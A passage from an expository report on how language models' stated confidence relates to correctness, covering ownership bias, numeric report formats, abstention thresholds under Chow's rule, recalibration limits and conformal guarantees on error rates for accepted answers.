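Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model is more confident in an answer when the answer appears to be its own. They showed each model a question and one of its four options, placing the option either in the model's previous message or in the user's. They then asked how likely the option was to be correct.

The models were more confident when the answer appeared in their own message. The average difference was 16 points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", 18 for percentages, and 27 for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". It varied widely between models. For percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 for Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2 was 8 to 22 points more confident in its own answers, depending on the method. The researchers call this *ownership bias* and suggest that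 a model treats having produced an answer as evidence that the answer is correct.

The confidence bonus a model gives its own answers was most noticeable for some wrong answers, which got almost no confidence as the user's and up to 60% as the model's own. A bonus that is larger at the low end makes confidence fall less as the true chance of being correct falls, whereas a fixed bonus would raise overconfidence equally at all levels. For example, if confidence of 0%, 50% and 100% in a user's answers becomes 60%, 80% and 100% in the model's own, confidence responds 60% less to the true chance of being correct.

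One simple proposed remedy is to present the model's answer as if the user had written it. This reduced ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on the method. The multiple-choice test probably exaggerates the benefit, because it covered all four options, three of which were always wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence would help. The remedy also worked on math problems and open-ended questions, usually with smaller gains. Correct and incorrect answers had broadly similar confidence in both formats, so there is little sign that the remedy improves ranking.

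### The format of the report

How a model expresses uncertainty can matter as much as how uncertain it is. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave 450 short logic stories to Qwen3-4B. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one. The story doesn't settle whether the pencil is in the blue box, so the model should express uncertainty. The answer was similarly open in 300 of the stories.

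The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of these open cases when it completed a sentence and could choose words such as "is" or "might". The figure was 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, where only a 5 counted as certain.

The researchers then looked at the model's internal *features*, patterns of activity that tend to occur with particular ideas or words. Many shared features supported answers that expressed certainty, but only a small group pushed the model toward expressing uncertainty. The researchers concluded that certainty is the default and that uncertainty has to override it. Strengthening 20 uncertainty features corrected up to 32 of 34 errors in the sentence format and 30 of 82 in the "I don't know" format, but only 1 of 241 in the rating format.

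This suggests that a model can have usable information about its uncertainty that its reported number does not reflect. However, the rating task is ambiguous, because a 5 could reasonably mean certainty that the story leaves the question open. The study also covers only one small model with its reasoning mode off.

An override that sometimes fails would explain errors at the highest confidence. It would not by itself explain why overconfidence grows as confidence falls, because when the override fails, the model's confidence stays at its highest level.

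A simpler possible problem with numeric reports is that models round them. In the LifeEval experiment, Michael and colleagues found that chat models rounded 91% of their confidence reports and reasoning models rounded 61%. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 rounded 90% of its reports and still adjusted its confidence well to difficulty, so rounding does not necessarily compress the range of reported confidence much.

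### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Many of these explanations could be true at once. Ownership bias and a default toward certainty could both compress stated confidence, and random error would then determine whether the result looks worst at low or high confidence. Training could create the default, strengthen the ownership bias, or do both.

The main disagreement is whether the model lacks information about its uncertainty or has it but loses it before stating its confidence. A researcher could train a probe on the model's internal activity and test it only on answers with low stated confidence. If the probe separates right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence does, the model has information that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. If neither the probe nor any other score can separate them, the explanation based on undetected gaps becomes more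 likely. The results from Mazzaccara and colleagues favor the view that the information is lost. Lee's age-matching task would be a good place to look for cases where it is missing.

A researcher could measure compression and random error separately by asking each LifeEval question in many wordings. The average report at each true probability would give the compression, and the scatter around that average would give the random error. The researcher could then use the formula to predict the confidence gradient. A large gap between the predicted and measured gradients would suggest that confidence does not fall in a straight line.

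To test the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers need a model that has not been through it. They could save copies of the model throughout training and ask each copy the same questions, recording its stated confidence and token probabilities. They could also ask about every answer twice, once as the model's own and once as the user's, to find out whether ownership bias grows during training or was there from the start.

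## Setting an abstention threshold with a distorted confidence score

A deferral system can fail in two ways when a model's confidence doesn't drop enough on answers that are likely to be wrong. The scores may be too high but still rank answers correctly by how likely they are to be right, and the operator can then fix the problem by moving the threshold. If the ranking itself is poor, no threshold works well. The same model can rank answers usefully on one task and misleadingly on another.

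### Chow's rule

The best threshold depends on what errors and deferrals cost. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a deferral costs $d$. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it costs $1-p$ on average. The system should therefore answer only when $1-p$ is no more than $d$, which means

$$p \ge 1-d.$$

Chow published this rule in 1970. If the loss from a deferral, $d$, is 0.3, the system should answer only when it has at least a 70% chance of being right. $d$ has to include every loss that results from deferring, including losses from mistakes by the person who receives the case. On yes-or-no questions, the rule never defers when $d$ is 0.5 or more, because the more likely of two answers always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

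*Answer or Abstain* (2026) explains how the scoring scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks is the same rule in another form. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, then answering scores at least as well as abstaining on average only when the chance of being right is at least $t$. This matches a deferral cost of $1-t$, so the nine-point penalty in Kalai and colleagues' example implies a deferral cost of 0.1.

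With a deferral cost of 0.2, Chow's rule only requires determining whether the probability is above 0.8, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. The decision is the same at 0.88 and 0.96. A confidence score can therefore be far from the true probability without changing the decision, as long as both are on the same side of the threshold.

### When the scale is wrong

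Sun and colleagues showed people answers from GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1, and the figures from that experiment can be used in a worked example. The models' stated confidence was above 90% in about 64% of cases, and those answers were right 78% of the time, compared with 51% for the rest. Suppose a deferral has a loss of 0.3, so the threshold should be a 70% chance of being right.

An operator who takes the scores literally will defer answers with stated confidence below 70%. But stated confidence was above 80% for about 95% of answers, so the operator will defer almost none of them. The system gets about 32% of questions wrong, for an average loss of about 0.32 per question. Deferring every question would reduce the loss to 0.30, so the operator would do better without the model.

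With a threshold of 90%, the system answers 64% of the questions and gets 22% of those wrong, which gives an average loss of 0.14 over all questions. Deferring the other 36% adds 0.11, bringing the total to 0.25.

| Policy | Share deferred | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0% | 0.32 |
| Defer below 70% stated confidence | Under 5% | About 0.32 |
| Defer everything | 100% | 0.30 |
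| Defer at 90% stated confidence or lower | 36% | 0.25 |
| Defer exactly the wrong answers | 32% | 0.09 |

The order of the scores was therefore good enough to be useful, though far from perfect. Compared with deferring everything, the 90% threshold saves about a quarter as much as a perfect score would.

The whole difference between the literal threshold and the better one comes from the answers that fall between them:

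$$\text{extra cost} = \text{share of answers between the thresholds} \times (1 - d - \text{their accuracy}).$$

Here that is roughly 0.36 × (0.70 − 0.51), or 0.07. A distorted scale does little damage if few answers fall in this range, or if their accuracy is only slightly below the required level.

The best policy also depends on $d$, the loss from a deferral. With these figures, splitting the answers at 90% gives the lowest loss of the practical policies in the table only when $d$ is between about 0.22 and 0.49. Below that range, the operator should defer everything, because even the high-confidence answers are not accurate enough, and above it, the operator should accept every answer.

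The right threshold also varies between models. Sun and colleagues fitted lines to each model's answers, and these show the stated confidence at which the model's accuracy reaches 70%.

| | Fitted accuracy at 100% confidence | Stated confidence needed for 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 96% |
| o1 | 86% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65% | None is high enough |
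| GPT-3.5 | 43% | None is high enough |
| People | 81% | 79% |

For people, a literal threshold of 70% would work almost as well as the ideal one, because their accuracy at 70% confidence is about 65%. For GPT-4o, most of the useful scale lies between 90% and 100%. If it reports confidence in multiples of 5, as it did throughout LifeEval, the operator mainly has to decide whether to accept answers at 95%.

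The 0.25 in the example is somewhat optimistic, because the threshold was chosen with the accuracy on both sides already known. The figures also combine three models, so part of the saving could come from deferring Llama 3.1 more often than o1. In practice, an operator needs graded answers from the same kind of task to find the threshold. Some methods choose a threshold that guarantees a limit on the error rate.

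### When the model applies the threshold

An operator can instead tell the model the threshold and let it decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers measured a model's confidence in its answers and later gave it a threshold for abstaining. The earlier confidence helped predict when the model would abstain, even after they accounted for the threshold and the question's difficulty.

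But the model gave its confidence too little weight. A one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold. If the operator raised the threshold by 10 points, the model's confidence would have to rise by about 15 points for it to be equally likely to answer.

A model can also follow the threshold and still answer nearly everything. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) compared models' decisions with their own stated confidence. Two open models, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, almost always acted in line with their stated confidence, but only because it was almost always above the threshold. An operator who checked only whether the models followed the threshold would not notice the problem.

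### When the order is wrong

Moving the threshold doesn't help if wrong answers often have higher scores than right ones. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a system with one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If the model's accuracy is $a$ when it answers everything, the best possible accuracy at coverage $c$ is

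$$\text{best accuracy}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a, \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a. \end{cases}$$

The *selective classification gap* is the accuracy a perfect ranking would achieve at a given coverage minus the system's actual accuracy at that coverage. In the example from Sun and colleagues, the models were right on 68% of all questions, so a perfect ranking would have let the system answer 64% of them without an error. Its actual accuracy at 64% coverage was 78%, a gap of 22 points.

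Rabanser and Papernot show that five sources of error together put an upper limit on the gap:

- Some questions are unpredictable. Even the best possible model cannot know the exact age at which a particular person will die.
- The model may be too weak to answer questions that a better one would get right.
- The score may rank answers in a different order from their true chances of being right. This is *ranking error*.
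- The operator has only a limited number of graded answers, so the measured accuracy and the chosen threshold are partly due to chance.
- Training may stop short of the best solution, or the questions may change after the system goes into use.

These sources can overlap. For example, a stronger model often makes fewer mistakes and also ranks its answers better, so an operator cannot always tell how much each contributes to the gap.

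Ranking error has an exact definition. Let $\eta$ be the true chance that an answer is right. At coverage $c$,

$$\text{ranking error}(c) = \mathbb{E}[\eta \mid \text{share } c \text{ with the highest } \eta] - \mathbb{E}[\eta \mid \text{share } c \text{ with the highest scores}].$$

It is the accuracy the system loses by accepting the wrong answers out of those available.

### What recalibration can change

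Recalibration usually replaces each score with the accuracy observed at that score. Most methods use a *monotone* map, which never reverses the order of two scores. The table uses six answers to illustrate the uses and limits of recalibration. The recalibrated values are assumed to come from a larger set of graded answers.

| Answer | Raw confidence | Recalibrated confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
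| A | 99% | 95% | Right |
| B | 97% | 80% | Right |
| C | 95% | 65% | Wrong |
| D | 93% | 60% | Right |
| E | 91% | 55% | Right |
| F | 89% | 45% | Wrong |

Mean raw confidence is 94%, and recalibration lowers it to 67%, which matches the accuracy of four out of six. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.3 for a deferral, and the threshold is 70%. Using the raw scores, the system gives all six answers and gets two wrong, for an average penalty of 0.33 per question. Using the recalibrated scores, it gives only A and B, both correct, and defers the other four questions, which lowers the average penalty to 0.20.

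No other cutoff on this list costs less than 0.20, because any cutoff that accepts D or E also accepts C. A perfect ranking would put C below them, so the system could give all four right answers and defer the other two, at a cost of 0.10. Recalibration cannot produce that ranking because it can only move the cutoff up or down the existing list.

For the same reason, if the operator fixes the coverage instead of the threshold, recalibration doesn't change which questions the system answers. A system that must answer half the questions accepts A, B and C with either set of scores, and its accuracy is 67%, whereas a perfect ranking would give 100%. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) notes that two common measures of selective prediction in language models also depend only on the order of the scores, so a monotone rescaling doesn't change them.

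Some recalibration methods do change the order slightly. Sorting scores into a few bins gives every answer in a bin the same value, so the system has to choose among them at random. If C, D and E all became 60%, the system would lose whatever information their raw order held. Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning for selective prediction.

*Temperature scaling* can reorder answers in a more useful way. It divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant of 2, for example, has the same effect as taking the square root of every probability and rescaling them to total 100%. Suppose one answer has a probability of 65%, with the rest spread over 35 alternatives at 1% each, and another has 60%, with a single rival at 40%. After scaling, the first falls to 19% and the second only to 55%, so their order reverses. This reordering requires the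 probabilities of several options, so it cannot happen when the only input is a single stated number.

The benefit is usually small. Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers of three sizes and found that temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed which answers ranked highest. They did only preliminary work on language models, but the argument about ranking is mathematical and applies to any score.

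When a confidence score does not reliably rank right answers above wrong ones, even the best cutoff discards many right answers to reach a low error rate. In a simulation reported in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71 had to discard 52% of its right answers to bring the error rate down to 5%. The share of right answers discarded fell below 5% only when AUROC was 0.95 or more.

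### Which problem models have

LifeEval provides the best evidence that some models' stated confidence ranks their answers well. Michael and colleagues found that the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability of being right averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. Correlation ignores scale, so a model can reach 0.94 and still be overconfident on hard questions. Michael and colleagues also call the test idiosyncratic, and it makes difficulty unusually easy to see because each question gives the margin of error.

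The 0.94 is also not comparable with most other published correlations, which use right-or-wrong outcomes instead of true probabilities. Outcomes depend partly on chance, so even a perfect score would not correlate perfectly with them. If the true chance of being right had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points on the questions from Sun and colleagues, a perfect score would have a correlation of only about 0.41 with whether GPT-4o was right. Under that assumption, the actual correlation of 0.27 suggests a correlation of roughly 0.65 with the true chance, which means the score ranks the questions moderately well.

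In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, coding agents did much worse, ranking finished patches barely better than chance. Recalibration would still save money. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, so accepting every patch would cost 0.65 per task, while deferring every patch would cost 0.30 if $d$ is 0.3. With recalibrated estimates, the system would correctly defer nearly every patch, but a person would then have to review them, so the agent's confidence would save almost no reviewing time.

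Li and colleagues tested research agents on 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Their confidence scores ranked finished answers with an AUROC of between 0.74 and 0.92. But even when the agents were 90% of the way through a task, no confidence score reached an average AUROC of 0.70, so a threshold would work poorly for deciding when to escalate mid-task.

The most troubling results come from the October 2026 study in which Lee asked six models to match three exam answers to their writers' ages. The table combines the four versions of the task in which models chose from the same three writers.

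| Model | Mean stated confidence | Standard deviation | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 68% | 7 points | +0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88% | 5 points | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 13 points | −0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 6 points | −0.14 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73% | 8 points | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 8 points | −0.27 |

Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and the relationship was weak. Lee points out that for the three models whose confidence was clearly negatively correlated with correctness, sending low-confidence answers to a person would tend to give the reviewer the better answers and leave the system to give the worse ones.

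In the basic version of the task, GPT-5.6 Sol was well calibrated on average, with 64% confidence and 63% accuracy, but its confidence gave no indication of which answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, averaging 67% confidence when 94% of its answers were right. Its average was just below a 70% threshold, so applying that threshold literally would defer many of its answers. With $d$ at 0.3, deferring all its answers would give a loss of 0.30 per answer, compared with 0.06 for accepting them all.

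These correlations are weak evidence of how the models behave on other tasks. Every model judged the same three texts repeatedly, so a model that was most confident about the text it most often misjudged would have a negative correlation for that reason alone. The significance tests also treat the three answers in a session as independent, although one wrong match makes another more likely. DeepSeek V4's confidence varied so little that a correlation with anything was unlikely. The study includes GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for comparison with newer ones.

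Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, whose confidence correlated with correctness at +0.27 on their factual questions but −0.27 on the age-matching task. Whether a model's confidence ranks its answers usefully therefore depends on the task as well as the model, so an operator cannot assume that a threshold that works on one task will work on another.

*Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) sorted models with a screening test and then measured selective prediction. Models that passed became more accurate as they answered fewer questions. In models that failed, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, or was higher for wrong answers, and these models gained nothing from abstaining. Among the models that passed, those that stood by nearly all their answers ranked them less well, because their confidence signals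 varied too little for a threshold to separate the answers well.

In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a trained confidence score had an AUROC of 0.88 on a set of reading questions but only about 0.6 on a set designed to provoke common misconceptions. The second set had 164 answers, and the 95% interval ran from about 0.5 to 0.7, so the score could have been anywhere from useless to moderately good on that set.

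### Order among the doubtful cases

AUROC measures how well confidence ranks all answers, but a deferral system depends mainly on the ranking near its threshold. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers. It states 95% confidence on 600 of them, and 570 of those are right. The other 400 have confidence scores between 60% and 80%. Half of these are right, and a higher score within this range doesn't make an answer more likely to be right.

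The overall AUROC of about 0.80 comes almost entirely from comparing the 600 confident answers with the 400 doubtful ones. Among the doubtful answers alone, AUROC is 0.5.

This does no harm if people can review all 400 doubtful answers, because the order of those answers then doesn't matter. But if they can review only 200, the system picks those 200 at random from the doubtful group. About 100 errors remain in that group, plus 30 among the confident answers, so about 130 of the 800 answers the system gives are wrong. If the doubtful answers were ranked perfectly, only 30 would be wrong.

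*On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) suggests *partial AUC* for such decisions, which uses only the part of the ROC curve where the system will operate. In one example, a school plans to use a model to flag 5% of students as likely to fail a course, so the model's performance when it flags 90% is probably irrelevant. Performance slightly to either side of the planned threshold may still matter, because real data change.

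A low AUROC within a narrow range does not by itself show that a score is defective. Answers in such a range have similar true chances of being right, so even an ideal score can separate them only slightly. For a perfectly calibrated score spread evenly between 60% and 80%, AUROC within that range is only about 0.58. A fair test would compare the model's AUROC within the range with this figure rather than with its AUROC for all answers.

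Few studies report how low-confidence answers rank against one another. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) had a language model judge its own answers to 100 school math problems and found that the model's judgments tracked correctness less closely on the harder ones. However, it sorted the problems by difficulty rather than confidence.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* reports an audit of six leading models. When the models had the full folder of documents, accuracy fell from 64% for answers with confidence in the 80s to 4% for those below 60. Confidence therefore ranked answers very usefully at the low end, although this result rests on only 159 answers. When the models had just the documents they needed, accuracy was no higher in the 80s than between 60 and 79, so confidence no longer ranked answers across those two ranges.

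### Premises 2 and 3

The evidence does not support, as a general rule, Premise 2's claim that confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones poorly at low certainty. The coding agents and most of the models in the age-matching task ranked their answers poorly over the whole range of confidence, which is a serious but different problem. The audit, which does cover low confidence, found that the scores ranked answers well in one condition and poorly in the other.

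Premises 1 and 2 also haven't clearly appeared together. GPT-4o and o1 had the steepest confidence gradients on the questions from Sun and colleagues, but their scores were informative enough for a higher threshold to help. GPT-3.5 comes closest to meeting both premises, because its overconfidence grew as its confidence fell and its confidence correlated only weakly with correctness (0.12). But it was too inaccurate at every confidence level for a 70% threshold to accept any of its answers.

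According to Premise 3, deferral depends on the score in the range where it is distorted. This is true when an operator reads stated confidence literally, as the 0.32 loss in the first example shows. If the operator instead sets the threshold from graded answers, the inflated scale no longer matters, but how the scores rank the cases still does. Poor ranking among doubtful cases is most harmful when reviewers can take only some of them, because the system must then use its least informative scores to choose which ones they see.

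## Statistical guarantees on the answers a model gives

A threshold chosen from graded answers may look better than it is because the sample was lucky. Several statistical methods allow for this and let an operator certify that the error rate among the answers a system gives will probably stay below a target. These methods use only the order of the confidence scores, so inflating the scores without reordering them doesn't affect the guarantee. But the guarantee applies to the average error rate over all accepted answers, and the rate for answers just above the threshold can be much higher.

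Many of these methods grew out of *conformal prediction*, which gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) credits Vladimir Vovk and collaborators with pioneering it in the 1990s. *Risk control* methods limit other kinds of error, such as wrong answers among those a system accepts.

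### Certifying a threshold

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a simple method for choosing the score threshold an answer must pass. The operator lists candidate thresholds in advance and grades a *calibration set*, a sample of the model's answers to the kind of question it will face. For each threshold, the operator calculates the error rate among the answers that pass and adds a margin for sampling error. The system then uses the lowest threshold for which the error rate plus the margin is within the target. If no threshold qualifies, the method cannot meet the target with that model, score and calibration set.

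If $k$ of the $n$ accepted answers are wrong, the simpler of their two bounds is

$$\text{upper bound} = \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of candidate thresholds, and $\delta$ is the highest probability of certifying a threshold that is too lenient that the operator will accept. The margin grows with $K$ because testing more candidates makes it more likely that a threshold that is too lenient will look acceptable by luck.

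Suppose an operator grades 2,000 answers, wants an error rate of at most 10%, sets $\delta$ at 5% and considers five thresholds.

| Threshold | Answers accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 600 | 5 | 0.8% | 7.0% |
| 95% | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 1,400 | 20 | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| 85% | 1,600 | 80 | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| 80% | 1,800 | 170 | 9.4% | 13.0% |

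The operator would choose 85%. The 80% threshold also has an observed error rate below 10%, but the true rate could easily be above 10%. Dong and Shinnou's other bound, the Clopper-Pearson bound, uses the exact binomial distribution and is usually tighter. With it, the bound for the 85% threshold would fall to about 6.4%, but the bound for the 80% threshold would be about 11.2%, still above the 10% limit.

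Without a large enough margin, the true error rate can exceed the target. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed a case with 25 calibration answers and a 20% target. In that case, an earlier method that picks the most lenient threshold passing a check on the observed errors has a true error rate of 20.8%.

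Dong and Shinnou tested their method on seven models and two question sets, using 100 random splits of the data for each. Average error rates were almost always below the target. However, they tried every score in the calibration set as a threshold without increasing the margin to account for the multiple tests. This is valid if the operator tests thresholds from strictest to most lenient and stops at the first failure, as Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) do in *SHIFT-JEV*. Dong and Shinnou's published procedure continues after a failure, so their formal guarantee does not cover the experiments.

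Such a guarantee is also easy to misread. It limits how often the whole procedure certifies a bad threshold, but a threshold that has passed can still have a greater than 5% chance of being bad. With a 5% target error rate, Vicuna 13B had no acceptable threshold in 86 of the 100 splits of a commonsense test, and the error rate in the other 14 averaged 5.5%. When most calibration sets fail, the few that pass tend to do so by luck.

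### What the operator can rely on

In the worked example, the operator has at most a 5% chance of certifying a threshold whose true error rate is above 10%. This holds only if new cases resemble the calibration set. The technical condition is *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the combined old and new cases is equally likely. The model and the prompt must also stay the same.

Some conformal methods give a weaker guarantee, that the error rate will meet the target on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), a system had a target of 6.5% wrong answers. With 500 calibration problems, its error rate averaged 6.4% over 2,000 random splits, but the standard deviation was 1.2 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded the target.

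*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a system answers a question wrongly from the error rate among the answers it gives. A system that answers 10 questions out of 100 and gets 5 of those wrong has a rate of 5% by the first measure and 50% by the second. An operator who wants to know how far to trust an answer needs the second measure.

A compressed confidence scale doesn't weaken any of these guarantees. If the model in the example reported 99.8% wherever it now reports 98%, and 99.1% wherever it now reports 85%, the operator could adjust the thresholds to match and accept the same answers. Recalibration doesn't increase coverage either. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that rescaling models' confidence separately for each African language lowered calibration error but did not change the share of questions the models could answer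 without exceeding their error rate in English.

A score that ranks answers poorly reduces coverage, the share of questions the model answers, but does not break the guarantee. With a 5% error target on the commonsense test, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of the questions and Qwen2.5-3B answered 18%, although Llama was wrong more often overall (27% compared with 24%). Llama's score must have been better at picking out its most reliable answers. If a score were no better than random, the error rate would be about the same at every threshold, and a model that was wrong 24% of the time could not meet a 5% target.

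### The worst of the accepted answers

The 85% threshold in the worked example accepts 1,600 answers, of which 5% are wrong. The 90% threshold accepts 1,400 of these, of which only 20 are wrong. The 200 answers with confidence between 85% and 90% therefore contain the other 60 errors, an error rate of 30%. A user who knew only that the system had a certified error rate of at most 10% would trust one of these 200 answers far too much.

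The system may also be answering questions that it should defer. If the penalty for deferring is 0.2, for example, the system should defer these 200 questions, because answering them carries an average penalty of 0.3. The 200 answers pass certification only because the other 1,400 are so accurate. This problem is worse for a model with a steep confidence gradient, such as GPT-4o.

Wang and colleagues report that, with a target error rate of 20%, Qwen2.5-32B could answer 67% of commonsense questions under a cautious threshold, with an error rate of 5.4%. Their method extended this to 78% of questions and raised the overall error rate only to 7.8%, but 23.4% of the newly accepted answers were wrong. The earlier method that they criticize answered almost every question and still met the target, with 16% wrong. Their figures imply that about 44% of the answers it added beyond the 78% were wrong.

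An operator who cares about the lowest accepted band can certify each band separately. In the worked example, the three bands above 90% would each meet the 10% target, but the band from 85% to 90% would not, so coverage would fall from 80% to 70%.

### Why no guarantee can cover every question

Guarantees can cover smaller and smaller groups of questions, but not each individual question. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. A 95% guarantee averaged over all patients could hold even if the predictions were always wrong for patients under 25. A guarantee for each patient would rule that out, but earlier work had proved that, without assumptions about the data, such a guarantee requires prediction ranges of infinite average length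 for almost every patient. Similarly, a deferral system could trivially meet a guarantee for each question by deferring every question.

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved a related limit for outcomes with two values, such as right and wrong. Suppose a model answers thousands of different questions and gets half of them right. Each answer might have had a 50% chance of being right, or half the answers might have had a 100% chance and the rest 0%, with no visible pattern to separate them. If each question appears only once, the graded answers look the same in both cases. An interval for the chance of being right on a particular question has to allow for both, so it must often stretch to 0% or 100%. Barber showed that the width of the intervals cannot shrink to zero, however many answers the operator grades.

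Relaxing the demand slightly, to a guarantee for every possible group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, does not help much. Barber and colleagues proved that a method can then do essentially no better than apply a much stricter guarantee to the population as a whole. To keep errors at 5% in every such group, the overall rate would have to be 0.5%. In the worked example, all 80 errors could fall in a group of 160 accepted answers, half of which would then be wrong.

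These results do not rule out guarantees that rely on assumptions about the data, such as that the model is about equally likely to answer similar questions correctly. Nor do they rule out guarantees for a limited number of groups chosen in advance, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats as achievable when the groups are large.

### Guarantees by group

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard science questions, with a target error rate of 10% in every group. They defined difficulty by the model's own confidence score, so the groups were confidence bands, and a system could tell which group a question belonged to before deciding whether to answer it.

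| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Error rate | Coverage, group thresholds | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85% | 7.0% | 48% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 6.7% | 48% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29% | 5.4% | 8% | 2.5% |

With group thresholds, Qwen3-4B answered only about half the questions, and its error rate was far below the limit the operator had set. The thresholds were this strict partly because guaranteeing all the groups at once requires a wider margin for each. Smaller groups also have fewer graded answers, which widens the margins further. The guarantee covers only the groups the operator defined. For example, certifying each confidence band would not reveal that a system was failing on questions about one particular drug.

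### When new cases differ from the calibration set

Salem and colleagues also calibrated a single threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then raised the share of hard ones to half. Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% target in 47% of trials and Llama in 32%. With a separate threshold for each group, neither model exceeded it in any trial, because changing the mix of groups does not change the error rate within each one. Even without a change in the mix, the single threshold exceeded the target in 9% to 11% of trials, above the intended limit of 5%. This is probably because the method tried 100 thresholds without widening its margin.

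Changing the prompt did more damage. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step, the error rate with the old threshold was 20.3%, twice the target. A new threshold based on answers to the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7% but cut coverage from 67% to 36%.

*Pause and Reflect* (2026) calibrated three models on an easier dataset and tested them on a harder one. Two had error rates several times the target, while the third stayed close to it. Calibrating on the harder dataset and testing on the easier one made the systems too conservative, which lowers coverage unnecessarily but is safer. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) also found that guarantees on the factual accuracy of generated text failed when the test data differed from the calibration data, and that a scoring method that seemed robust with one model could fail with another.

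The quality of the score matters more when the test data differ from the data used to set the threshold. Saeed and colleagues certified thresholds for three small models and tested them on ten kinds of shifted data, such as unfamiliar topics or answer lists that omit the correct option. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 5 to 15 of 27 tests when the score was the model's highest option probability, and in 3 to 5 when the score was trained to predict errors. The trained score had an advantage because its training included two other kinds of shifted data. Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for shifts the operator has not sampled.

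Error rates do not always rise when the evidence gets worse. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, first with up to 18 frames from each video and then with 6. Ortiz used a confidence threshold of 0.71 for accepting answers, which he picked from a range of values without certifying it. With only 191 accepted answers, the upper bound on the error rate would have been about 14%.

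| | Up to 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, all valid answers | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Error rate, accepted answers | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| Coverage | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Error rate, accepted descriptive answers | 7.4% | 13.6% |
| Error rate, accepted temporal answers | 17.0% | 7.5% |

The error rate among accepted answers stayed the same because the system answered fewer questions. When two-thirds of the frames were removed, mean confidence fell by only about 3 points, and accuracy fell by only about 4 because many questions were still answerable from 6 frames. Confidence therefore fell nearly as much as it should have, so the small drop does not justify Ortiz's conclusion that the model's confidence fails to track the available evidence.

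The results by question type are more worrying. For descriptive questions, such as what an object is, coverage stayed at 81% and the error rate nearly doubled, though the counts are small (6 errors became 11). Fewer errors on questions about the order of events kept the average stable, which hid the increase. Token probability also responded less than stated confidence. In a separate test, when the model saw only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell by 5 points, while the mean probability of its chosen option fell by 1.

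After a shift, the operator can grade new answers and reset the threshold. In *Pause and Reflect*, 25 graded prompts from the new dataset were enough to bring errors back under control, though the model answered fewer questions. Salem and colleagues could certify nothing with 25, because even 25 correct answers out of 25 leave an upper bound of about 11% on the error rate. The results differ mainly because *Pause and Reflect* controls errors on average over possible calibration sets, which takes less data than being 95% sure that errors are controlled with the one set the operator has.

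## Handing uncertain cases to people

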